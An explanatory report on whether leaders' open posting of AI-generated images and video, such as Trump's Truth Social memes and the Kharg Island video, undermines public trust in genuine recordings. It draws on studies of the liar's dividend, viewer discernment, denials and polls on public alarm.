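# Does Official Use of AI-Generated Images and Video Erode Trust in Authentic Evidence?

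## What are officials posting, and what would count as a loss of trust?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Political campaigns have used them since the early 2020s. Since 2025, a US president, official government accounts and at least one other head of government have posted them openly, mostly to flatter a leader or mock an opponent. Many of the posts are jokes not meant to pass for real. Some researchers and journalists worry that the habit could still undermine authentic evidence, meaning genuine recordings and photographs offered as proof that something happened. People used to fabrications from their leaders might become less alarmed by them or start to doubt real footage. They might also get better at telling the two apart.

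A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A soft fake is a humorous or flattering AI-generated portrayal of a politician, usually recognisable as artificial; the researcher Rumman Chowdhury coined the term in 2024 for content that softens a candidate's image. Elite normalisation is the process by which leaders and official bodies make synthetic media seem an ordinary part of politics by using it openly and repeatedly. In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), UCLA professor Ramesh Srinivasan describes a similar effect, saying that when the White House shares AI content, ordinary people feel invited to do the same and other people in power feel permitted to. This is a prediction about norms, and testing it requires evidence of what the public sees as ordinary, since a count of posts can show only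 that leaders use synthetic media.

### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the maker left the use of AI obvious or hid it, and by whether the portrayal promoted or disparaged its subject. The use of AI can be obvious from a watermark or label, but more often it is obvious from a cartoonish or hyperreal look.

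| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | Soft fake: Indian influencers surround Prime Minister Narendra Modi with religious iconography | "Auth fake": a campaign dubs a candidate's speech into other languages, with the candidate's permission |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": a face-swap puts two Indian opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene in which the characters bemoan their failures | Deepfake, in a narrow sense: an altered video shows a US member of Congress backing a Taiwanese party |

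The grid is based on interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the 2024 national elections in both places. In Taiwan the team spoke to people who track and counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make the material, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers. They then reviewed every case where an interviewee used the word "deepfake" or described a use of generative AI. Nearly all the interviewees were experts or insiders, so the grid reflects what makers did and intended but is weak evidence of how audiences responded to the material.

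The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they found they could do so without deceiving anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, recalled making a soft fake "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial, and he thought the message still got through. Other creators feared defamation charges, or losing future clients if they were caught deceiving people. It is unclear how far these concerns would restrain a head of state. A president has no clients to lose and less reason to fear prosecution, so official accounts might move more easily from obvious AI content to hidden AI content. This is an inference from the creators' reasons, and Daepp and colleagues did not test whether it holds for presidents.

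Whether an image is an obvious joke or a hidden fabrication also depends on the viewer. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic altered photograph of an arrested lawyer. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online would recognise it at once as a meme, but that their grandparents might not, because it looks real.

Studies define "deepfake" differently, so their figures often cover different things. Daepp and colleagues use the word only for portrayals that are both hostile and hidden. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any AI-generated image, including art unrelated to politics. The definition above falls between the two, since it requires a realistic portrayal of a real person but not malice or concealment.

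### The record of official posts

The best-documented case is Donald Trump's account on Truth Social, his own social network. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that the account shared 36 posts using AI between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump and the administration, 12 degraded opponents, and three made a point about an issue. One of the three showed the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation", while critics were attacking Trump for accepting a luxury jet from Qatar. The White House account on X had also made at least 14 AI posts.

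The flattering posts showed Trump as a pope, a king and Superman. The most shared post, with about 19,400 shares, was a hostile fake video from 29 September 2025. It put a sombrero and a handlebar moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and made Senator Chuck Schumer appear to say that nobody likes Democrats. The second most shared, with 14,600 shares, was a flattering image of Trump on a dark street in a pin-stripe suit and a fedora. PolitiFact's categories match the promotional and derogatory rows of the grid well, but Tuquero did not sort the posts by how obvious the fabrication was.

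A later count by the Financial Times, which The Irish Times (2026) republished, found at least 75 AI posts in the first months of 2026. Of these, 57 appeared in the first three weeks of May and eight in April, leaving ten for January through March. The rate had been a few posts a month for most of 2025 and early 2026, then jumped about sevenfold in May. On the evening of 9 May, Trump's account posted an AI image of him watching burning warships through binoculars. Nine seconds later it posted a caricature of Illinois governor JB Pritzker behind piles of fast food, and more posts followed over the next quarter of an hour.

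The account posted AI images in larger bursts over the summer. Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) reported more than 40 within a few hours on 26 July. Raw Story is a partisan outlet and its count is informal, but if it is roughly right, the account posted more AI images that afternoon and evening than PolitiFact had found in nine months.

There are several reasons not to join these figures into one trend line. The Financial Times used a conservative method and probably missed some posts, and its reporters and PolitiFact's may have counted different things as AI. The total also includes material that other people made and Trump's account only shared, and it is often unclear whether Trump or an aide posted an item. Fake posts attributed to Trump circulate too. Payne (2026), in *Trump Did NOT Post Photo Of Himself In Military Uniform*, checked a widely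 shared claim that Trump had posted a picture of himself in uniform, covered in medals, and found no trace of it on the account. Even in the busy spring of 2026, AI items made up under 3% of the more than 2,700 posts the Financial Times examined, though they attract far more attention than that share would suggest.

### From cartoons to plausible events

AM 920 The Answer's *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking* described the portraits of 2025 as "self-evident in their fictitiousness". An exception that year was a fake Fox News segment that Trump's account shared in September and later deleted. It showed Trump promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds that cure all disease. In 2026, official accounts posted more material that a reasonable person could take for a record of a real event.

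The clearest example comes from the war between the United States and Iran. In late July, Ben Ari (2026), in *Trump releases AI images of attack on Kharg*, reported that Trump had released still images of a huge assault on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal. On 30 August, Trump posted an AI video captioned "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" American and Iranian forces had traded attacks hours earlier, for the first time since July. Stewart and Lawder (2026), in *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*, reported for Reuters that they could not at first tell whether the post was a threat or whether an attack was taking place. Several hours later there was still no evidence of one. Al-Monitor (2026) later reported that no attack had occurred and that Iran had called the post "laughable". In *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026), Lead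 Stories quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that Trump was "sending a message to the Iranians".

The Kharg video is hard to classify using this field's terms. It shows a place rather than a person, so it is not a deepfake. It also does not fit easily into Daepp and colleagues' grid, which sorts portrayals of politicians. Yet it bears more directly on authentic evidence than any picture of Trump as pope, because it imitated footage of a military strike that could have happened that night.

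Smaller cases followed in September. One was an AI-made picture of the actor Robert De Niro, a fierce critic of Trump, in a shirt reading "Trump Is My President", which Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) traced to the president's account. Another was a photograph of Trump with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that had been altered, though accounts differ on how. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*, both first ladies seem to have vanished, leaving only the aide Natalie Harp in the background. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) instead describes an official being replaced with Harp. The disagreement suggests how hard it is to reconstruct a competent edit, even when a genuine original exists.

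Officials have added realistic items but still post cartoons. On 4 August, between the two Kharg posts, the account showed Trump standing between the Second World War generals George Patton and Douglas MacArthur. *Trump DID Post AI-Generated Image Of Himself With Patton, MacArthur* (Payne, 2026) confirmed that the image was AI-made. Because PolitiFact sorted posts by purpose and the Financial Times sorted them mainly by date, the case for a shift towards realism rests on individual examples. These are striking, but they don't show what share of official posts a viewer might mistake for a photograph.

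### Other parties and other countries

Democrats do this as well. California Governor Gavin Newsom has repeatedly used AI-generated images to ridicule Trump. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress who sought the Democratic nomination for governor of New Jersey in 2025, ran a television ad that used AI to show him as a shirtless boxer trading punches with Trump. Huamani likewise found AI-edited pictures circulating "across the political spectrum" after federal officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026. The two sides differ in volume, though. NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* judged that few politicians, if any, post more synthetic media than Trump. This complicates research in the United States, because viewers' reactions to official AI posts will be hard to separate from their opinions of him.

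Political use of AI-generated media was established in India before Trump returned to office. In the 2024 campaign, candidates' teams commissioned holiday greetings in the candidates' cloned voices and dubbed speeches into languages they did not speak. Influencers pasted Modi's likeness onto a dancing rapper, and political consultants such as Shrivastav also made openly artificial soft fakes. The Indian material therefore fell in both columns of the grid. Daepp and colleagues found that creators often kept the use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

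In October 2025, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's X account posted an image of Trump wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal, with Netanyahu beside him. The Israeli government made this soft fake to please Trump, who shared it three days later. Tuquero recorded more than 6,000 reposts and 31,000 likes.

Evidence from Canada suggests that heavy use by prominent figures is not inevitable. Livernoche and colleagues ran an automatic detector over 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the 2025 federal election, and it flagged 5.9% as AI-generated. On X, the accounts that posted the most AI images had modest followings, widely followed accounts posted few, and AI images drew only 0.5% of all views. The team did not analyze official or party accounts separately, so the result applies to politicians only to the extent that they are among the widely followed accounts.

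### Four outcomes that people run together

The experts Huamani interviewed about the altered arrest photograph described different losses of trust, though critics of the practice tend to talk about "trust" in general. Michael Spikes of Northwestern University spoke of confidence in the federal government as a source of accurate information. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, doubted whether viewers would know what is real "when the stakes are a lot higher". Srinivasan described people who no longer know where to turn for reliable information. Any of these losses could occur without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

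Alarm is how worried a person is about synthetic media, or how wrong they think it is to post it. A survey question can measure it. Belief in a particular real recording means accepting a genuine clip as genuine after watching it, which an experimenter can measure only by showing people such a clip. Trust in institutions is confidence in a government, a court or a news organisation. Discernment is the ability to tell real from fake, and measuring it requires a test with many real and fake items.

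These can easily change independently. Someone may stop believing anything the White House posts but still believe a bystander's phone video. Someone else may find a soft fake funny, feel no alarm, and still tell real pictures from fake ones as well as before. A third person may score highly on a test of fifty neutral images and then reject a genuine clip that embarrasses their own party. This last reaction is what matters for the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence against them fake.

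Not every fall in trust is harmful. A reader who saw the Kharg video and is cautious about the next unlabelled explosion that account posts has learned from experience. That caution starts to damage trust in authentic evidence when it spreads to real recordings, including official footage of a real strike that the government would want people to believe.

### Discernment and general suspicion

Discernment can be measured as the share of fakes that people call fake minus the share of real items that they call fake. For example, when Livernoche and colleagues tested their detector on images whose status they had verified by hand, it flagged 77.9% of the fakes and 0.8% of the real ones, a difference of 77.1 percentage points.

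General suspicion is a greater readiness to call any item fake, whether or not it is real. It can look like improved skill. Suppose a group of viewers calls 80% of fakes and 10% of real items fake. After a year of official AI posts, the same group calls 90% of fakes and 20% of real items fake. The viewers now catch more fakes, but they also reject twice as many real items. The difference between the two rates is still 70 percentage points, so the viewers are no better at telling fake items from real ones. They are just more willing to call items fake.

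In a test that is half real and half fake, viewers get 85% of the answers right both before and after the change, so it looks harmless. Real feeds have a different mix, so the table applies both sets of rates to 1,000 images of which 59 are fake, the proportion that the Canadian detector flagged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 80% | 90% |
| Real items called fake | 10% | 20% |
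| Discernment | 70 points | 70 points |
| Fakes caught, out of 59 | 47 | 53 |
| Real images rejected, out of 941 | 94 | 188 |
| Judgements that are correct | 89% | 81% |

The suspicious viewers catch six more fakes, but they also mistake 94 more real images for fakes. The share of their "fake" judgments that are correct falls from about a third to a little over a fifth. The rarer fakes are among the images people actually see, the more real images viewers wrongly reject for each additional fake they catch.

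Psychologists often use another measure, d′ (d-prime), which converts both percentages to positions on a bell curve before subtracting. Here d′ is 2.12 both before and after, so it supports the same conclusion as the simple gap. The two measures can disagree when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is one reason to look at both percentages as well as a summary score.

If viewers went from doubting 80% of fakes and 10% of real items to doubting 90% and 10%, they would have learned to spot fakes better. If they became complacent, both figures would fall, for instance to 75% and 5%, and they would believe more real items but also more fakes. A move to 80% and 20% would be a plain loss, because they would doubt more real items without spotting more fakes. An experiment that uses only fakes cannot distinguish learning from general suspicion, since the first figure rises from 80% to 90% in both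 cases. An experiment that uses only real items can detect the rise from 10% to 20%, but cannot show whether viewers have become warier of everything or just worse at the task.

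## How could an official's joke make people doubt a real video?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Most of the harms they list come from people believing a fake, such as a forged video of a candidate released on the eve of an election, but the liar's dividend comes from people doubting a real recording. Someone caught on video calls it a deepfake, and the public takes the claim seriously because it has heard how convincing fakes can be. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so warnings meant to protect people also help liars. "Fake news" was already a common reply to damaging reports, and they expected "deep-fake news" to follow.

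They were not writing about leaders who post synthetic media openly. Applying their argument to soft fakes also requires assuming that an AI picture of the president as pope teaches people, as a public warning would, that convincing fabrications are common and easy to make. This is plausible, but viewers might learn only what kind of images the president likes.

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) uses "evidentiary erosion" for the gradual process by which authentic recordings become easier to dismiss, and "liar's dividend" for cases where public figures deliberately exploit the uncertainty. Either could happen without the other, so a public figure could try claiming that a real recording is fake even before any erosion had taken place.

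### Four routes from a joke to a doubted video

People who see many official fakes may come to think that more of what they see is fake. The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains this argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes have the same colouring as venomous coral snakes, and the more king snakes there are in an area, the less that colouring indicates whether a snake is dangerous.

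Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a voter watching a political recording that has passed an automatic detector, which catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Suppose one recording in ten is fake. Of every 1,000 recordings, the detector passes 855 genuine ones and 30 fakes, so the voter should be 97% sure that any one of them is genuine. If three in ten are fake, the figure falls to 88%. If 5.9% are fake, the share of images that Livernoche and colleagues' detector flagged in Canada, it would be 98%.

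Official posts may create general suspicion by raising people's estimate of how much is fake. If so, people who have seen several of these posts should give a higher number when a researcher asks what share of political videos is AI-made. They should also doubt real clips from every source, including bystanders and politicians who have never posted a fake.

An official account may also stop vouching for what it posts. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, points out that people who tell others something imply that they mean it and know what they are talking about. Those who regularly pass on misinformation get a reputation as liars or idiots. Publishing a video plausibly carries a similar promise. When a defence ministry releases footage of a strike, part of the reason to believe it is that the ministry stands behind it. An account gives up that promise when it mixes jokes,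 altered photographs and real footage without marking which is which. The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta says in Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* that manipulative official images repeatedly send people the message "that the U.S. government can't be trusted".

In this case, the doubt should be limited to the account that posted the fakes. Viewers who had seen them would believe a genuine clip less if it was attributed to the White House, but just as much as before if it was attributed to a news agency. They would believe a bystander's video less only if they were relying on an official to confirm it.

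A weaker norm against fabrication would take longer to have an effect. American newspapers freely printed retouched and composite pictures in the late nineteenth century. The historian Andie Tucher has traced how news photographers later built a professional identity around truthfulness and turned "faker" into an insult. A leader who posts fabrications and faces no consequences could weaken that norm. Srinivasan predicted something similar when he said that others would feel permitted to do the same. Surveys would then show less disapproval, and campaigns and agencies that had avoided realistic fakes would begin to post them. Doubt about real clips would come last, and it would be at least partly justified, because a larger share of clips would be fake.

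Finally, the jokes may give people an excuse. Once everyone has seen a president share AI video, anyone caught on camera can say "it's AI" without having to explain what that means. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they help keep testimony honest. They can expose lies, as when a tape from June 1972 later revealed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry, after he had spent months denying any part in the cover-up. They also discourage lies, since public figures know that somebody may have recorded them. A believable excuse weakens both effects. If the jokes work this way, people should doubt a clip only after somebody has denied it, and those who want the denial to be true should doubt it most. Experiments on false denials test this directly.

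### What a denial is worth

How much a denial should change a viewer's confidence in a clip depends on how sure the viewer already was, how often the politician denies fake clips, and how often he denies genuine ones. Suppose he denies every fake clip and half of the genuine ones, and a viewer is 95% sure that a damaging clip is genuine. Out of 1,000 such clips, 950 would be genuine and he would deny 475 of them. The other 50 would be fake and he would deny them all. Of the 525 clips he denies, 475 are genuine, so after a denial the viewer should still be about 90% sure that the clip is genuine.

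The same denial has a much larger effect on a viewer who was only 80% sure to begin with. In this case, 800 of 1,000 clips are genuine. The politician denies 400 of those and all 200 fakes, so only 400 of the 600 denied clips, or 67%, are genuine. This viewer's belief drops by about 13 points, compared with about 5 for the confident viewer.

Official jokes could therefore do more damage when combined with a denial than on their own. If a year of AI posts lowered a viewer's confidence that a video is real from 95% to 80%, the posts alone would account for a drop of 15 points. After a denial, that viewer would be 24 points less confident than someone who heard the same denial but had never seen the posts.

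The denial is this persuasive only because the politician doesn't deny every genuine clip. In the table, he still denies every fake, but how often he denies genuine clips varies.

| Share of genuine clips he denies | Belief after a denial, starting from 95% | Belief after a denial, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 80% |

An official who denies everything is as likely to deny a genuine clip as a fake one, so his denial should not change viewers' minds about whether a clip is real. Denials are most useful to officials who rarely lie, and each exposed false denial makes the next one less convincing.

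Because this politician denies every fake, a viewer who hears no denial can be certain that the clip is genuine. That certainty about the 475 undenied clips offsets the lower belief in the 525 denied ones, so the confident viewer's average belief across all 1,000 clips stays at 95%. Selective denial shifts doubt towards the clips the politician most wants to discredit, without increasing doubt overall.

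However, the person who denies the clip may not be the one who makes the jokes. Suppose a president's posts have made viewers more suspicious of all video, and a mayor with a good reputation, who denies only one genuine clip in ten, is caught on camera. When the mayor denies the clip, viewers' belief that it is real now falls to 29%, whereas before the president's posts it would have fallen only to 66%. The president's own denials might have very little effect by then. On this arithmetic, other people could get much of the benefit of an official's fabrications.

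All this assumes that viewers reason about probabilities, which Darapaneni and colleagues doubt most voters do. They suggest that fakes may do less harm by fooling people than by making them feel free to disbelieve what is genuine. A committed supporter may welcome a denial even if it gives no information about whether the video is real.

### Reasons to expect less harm

People may stop believing an office known for fabrication when it calls a recording fake. Two of Rini's examples show how an unconvincing claim about a recording can hurt the person who makes it. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard his own voice through his own body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon resigned. A year earlier,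 Trump had hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. When he failed to produce any, many observers believed him less and Comey more. If official AI posts have a similar effect, viewers should be less likely to believe the White House when it calls a clip fake than to believe the same claim from an office with no record of fabrication.

Viewers may also keep jokes and evidence apart. Harris argues that fakes undermine real recordings only when they are both convincing and relevant. Lies on a used-car lot are a reason to doubt the dealer's claims about the cars, but not what people elsewhere say about other things. By this reasoning, a picture of Trump as Superman should give viewers no reason to doubt phone footage of a shooting. DiResta likewise distinguishes obvious propaganda, where "no one is fooled", from images that officials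 intend to be manipulative.

Some evidence suggests that a general loss of trust need not spread to every judgement. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* reports three preregistered studies, which found that people's general trust in others did not affect whether they judged particular statements to be true. This evidence is indirect, though, because the participants judged statements and not videos, and the studies compared more and less trusting people without making anyone less trusting. Keeping distrust from spreading also depends on officials sticking to obvious jokes. The altered arrest photograph and the Kharg video were realistic and concerned matters on which people needed accurate news.

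Obvious fakes might even give people useful practice in judging media. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue that courts could cope with fakes that are indistinguishable from real recordings in every respect. Courts have long dealt with lying witnesses and photographs that anyone could fake by letting each side challenge the other's evidence and by examining the context. The three also expect jurors, and eventually the public, to become better judges of media as they stop taking it at face value. A steady supply of AI portraits from the White House could conceivably speed this up.

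Viewers would benefit much more from learning to ask where a clip came from and who else recorded the event than from learning to spot visual flaws. DiResta says the best AI photographs are now "virtually impossible" for people to identify by eye.

### The pull towards belief

People also have a strong tendency to believe what they are told. According to communication scholar Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, the possibility of a lie does not even occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. In *Truth Default Theory*, Levine considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work without this trust. In psychology laboratories, for example, research assistants often pose as fellow participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*).

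People also tend to trust video because it looks real, a tendency researchers call the realism heuristic. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been slow and expensive. AI has made faking them much faster and cheaper, but people may keep trusting them out of habit.

Levine's theory is about people lying to each other, so applying it to official posts is an inference. The theory suggests that a joke someone saw last week will not usually make them suspicious of a real clip they see today. A denial is much more likely to do so, because it raises the possibility of fakery while people are thinking about the clip. If the theory applies here, false denials are a more likely source of harm than a general rise in suspicion.

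Even suspicious people usually believe more than they doubt. Levine and Steve McCornack found this in an experiment published in 1990, in which they made participants suspicious, and Levine has never found the opposite bias in his own data. Suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising the truth, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

A reason for doubt may matter less when the evidence is strong. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment. Telling them that the speaker might have a motive to lie lowered their belief in the weaker statements but not in the best one. By analogy, a denial might make people doubt a short, blurry clip more than a clear one with several witnesses.

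An episode from early 2026 suggests that people still believe images by default even when official fakes are common. After a man attacked Representative Ilhan Omar at a town hall meeting, AI-made pictures of her smiling beside him spread on Facebook and X. Mother Jones found that most commenters under one such post thought the picture was real, while a few said it was AI and others could not tell. One comment thread proves little, but the picture was crude and the White House had already been posting memes for a year.

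Under the theory, asking people whether a clip is real also triggers suspicion, so experiments may record doubts that participants would not have had at home.

### When more doubt is the right response

People should be less sure of what they see when more fakes are in circulation. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, if fakes rise from one in ten videos to three in ten, a viewer's confidence that a video is real should fall from 97% to 88%. A viewer who stays at 97% is complacent, while one who drops to 60% has overreacted. To judge whether the public has become too suspicious, researchers therefore need to estimate how many fakes people encounter as well as measure their doubt.

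Viewers should also doubt some videos more than others. Harris compares a video of a politician uttering a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Software can fake both equally well, but someone is much more likely to fake the slur, so that video deserves more caution. For Harris, the threat to knowledge depends on how likely convincing and relevant fakes are in a given setting. If the mere ability to make fakes were enough to undermine knowledge, no one could have gained knowledge from photographs alone in the decades since editing software became common.

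*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* supports more doubt, arguing that even rare, sophisticated deepfakes could make true beliefs from online video "unsafe", meaning that the viewer could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. This may be right about what counts as knowledge, but it does not mean the viewer should disbelieve the video. A person can lack knowledge in this strict sense and still be right to be very confident that a clip is genuine.

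Too much doubt also does harm. Harris notes that people who distrust authentic recordings miss out on true beliefs. Chesney and Citron add that when the public loses faith in what it sees and hears, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent", and few people are more prominent than a president. Levine advises people to be suspicious where deception is common or dangerous, but to trust where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm.

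Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes a similar rule for the International Criminal Court. The side presenting a video would first have to show where it came from. An opponent who wanted the judges to examine it more closely would then need a concrete reason to doubt that particular video, though not proof that it was fake. Saying "this could be fake" would not be enough. Applied outside court, the rule would not let viewers dismiss a bystander's footage of a shooting just because the president once posted a picture of himself as pope.

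Dashti wants the threshold for challenging a video to be low enough that a defendant who cannot afford forensic experts can meet it. If judges ignored every objection until someone proved a video false, poorer parties could not challenge questionable evidence. But if judges demanded full forensic tests of every recording simply because AI exists, trials would slow down and courts would lose genuine footage from war zones. Witnesses there film on ordinary phones, and messaging apps often strip out the data showing when and where they filmed.

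## Does treating fabrication as a joke make the public less alarmed?

In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, was one of three activists who had entered a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, to confront a pastor who was also acting field director of the local Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) office. The White House soon posted the same photograph with her face altered so that she seemed to be sobbing. *Beware* (2026), a post by the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), adds that the edit darkened her skin. When people objected, deputy communications director Kaelan Dorr wrote on X that the "memes will continue", and deputy press secretary Abigail Jackson mocked the critics.

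David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme seemed like an attempt to shield it from criticism by presenting it as a joke, like the White House's earlier cartoons. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. Michael Spikes objected that such images fix an idea of an event in people's minds without showing what happened. EFF rejected the joke defence and called the post a lie to the whole world.

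Zach Henry, the Republican consultant, generally praised the White House's social media work. He saw an advantage even in the confusion, because older people who thought the picture was real would ask their children or grandchildren about it, and a fierce reaction would help it spread. This is an odd defence of a joke, since it works best if some people believe the picture is real.

If calling a fabrication a meme works as Rand suspects, the label should make people mind the fabrication less. Their objections should also weaken as the posts accumulate if repeating this wears down their resistance.

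### Alarm before the official posts began

The most detailed evidence on public alarm predates Trump's return to office. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) report three studies of more than 7,600 Americans, run between April and June 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The studies are about parties and candidates, so applying them to a president's account is an inference.

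In the first study, 1,199 people each read nine of 15 short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI. Five descriptions were about running a campaign, five about reaching voters and five about deceiving them. Quotas for age, gender, region and education made the sample resemble the electorate. People rated how much each use worried them, whether it broke the norms of campaigning, and whether it would get voters more involved. For five of the uses, the table gives the share who answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

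| Use of AI | Worried | Saw a norm violation | Expected more voter involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive deepfake attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% | 29% |
| Deceptive deepfake promoting the candidate | 72% | 69% | 36% |
| Benign deepfake | 56% | 57% | 40% |
| Writing campaign material | 63% | 55% | 30% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% | 42% |

Benign deepfakes worried fewer people than AI-written campaign material did, which suggests that people cared more about a campaign's aims than about its technique. People might therefore be more lenient toward a joke, but only to a degree, since more than half were worried even by the benign deepfakes. Deceptive fakes worried as many people when they promoted a candidate as when they attacked an opponent. A soft fake is probably closer to the benign deepfake, but the study did not test one.

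The second study was an experiment with 1,985 people in four groups of about 500. Three groups read about campaigns using AI to deceive, to reach voters or to run operations, and the fourth was a control. Those who read about deception were more worried than any other group and more likely to see a violation of norms. They also reported feeling less personal control. Support for completely stopping AI development and use was 29% in the control group and 38% among people who had read about deception. Given sampling error in groups of this size, the true difference could be from about 3 to 15 points.

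A few examples of political fabrication made participants more worried, which counts against the idea that hearing about it makes people less concerned. Jungherr and colleagues analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections and found that 64% discussed deceptive uses, so many participants had probably read about deepfakes before they saw these examples.

However, the experiment measured only people's immediate reactions to reading one written description in June 2024, with no images or video. People who see official AI posts every week for a year could easily become more alarmed at first and then get used to them.

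### Disapproval without a penalty

Alarm would matter more to politicians if it reduced their support. The third study tested whether it does, among 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 Independents. Within each group, some people read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read about the same behaviour by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party were more likely than the control group to see a violation of norms, but they liked the party just as much. Opponents and Independents did not rate the party lower either. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a substantial effect can be ruled out, and found no substantial shift in any group.

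The team had expected partisans to excuse their own party while others punished it. Loyalty could explain why supporters did not react, and opponents may have already disliked the party too much to rate it lower. Neither explanation works well for Independents. The text made Democrats more willing to halt AI whichever party it accused, so it was strong enough to change some minds. People seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians who used it.

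A party that uses a fake therefore loses little and keeps whatever it gains, while the public's anger falls partly on AI developers and on campaigns that use AI honestly. That anger may not lead to new laws. The researchers give the example of gun control, where Congress has not acted despite strong public concern. They also warn that repeated violations without consequences could slowly reduce confidence in elections, even though reading about deception once did not change how fair people thought elections were.

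A case from April 2026 looks similar. Trump shared an image of himself in white and red robes, with light coming from one hand and his other hand on a sick man's forehead. Critics called it blasphemous, and by the next morning it was gone from his account. He later said he thought it showed him as a doctor. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported a Washington Post–ABC News–Ipsos poll of 2,560 adults, which found that 87% of Americans reacted negatively to the post, as did 79% of Republicans. About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked it, but roughly seven in ten still approved of Trump's performance as president.

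The deletion suggests that anger can restrain a politician when it comes from his own supporters. It is weaker evidence of alarm about fabrication, because many people probably objected to the religious content and would have disliked a painting of the same scene. The poll cannot show how popular Trump would have been among evangelicals if he had never posted the image. It does show that a group of voters can strongly disapprove of a post and still approve of the person who posted it, as happened in the experiment.

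Europeans may be similarly selective. Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland after the 2024 European Parliament elections. Respondents were especially concerned about AI-generated video, but they accepted politicians' use of generative AI to create disinformation when it concerned an important issue and matched their existing beliefs. This goes further than the American result, in which people recognised their own party's deception as a violation but forgave it. The two studies asked different questions, so they do not show that Europeans are more tolerant overall.

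### What people think of the official posts

Polls show that most Americans dislike Trump's AI-generated posts. In October 2025, YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025) reported the reactions of 1,091 adults to three videos from his Truth Social account. One showed him dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet, another showed Barack Obama under arrest and in prison, and the third showed a rebuilt Gaza with a golden statue of Trump. In February 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) asked more generally whether it is acceptable for a president to post "content about real events that has been altered by AI". The table gives the share who disapproved of each video or called the practice unacceptable.

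| | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage from a fighter jet | 70% | 96% | 72% | 43% |
| Obama under arrest | 69% | 95% | 73% | 38% |
| Gaza with a golden statue | 66% | 93% | 71% | 35% |
| AI-altered content about real events | 74% | 91% | 77% | 57% |

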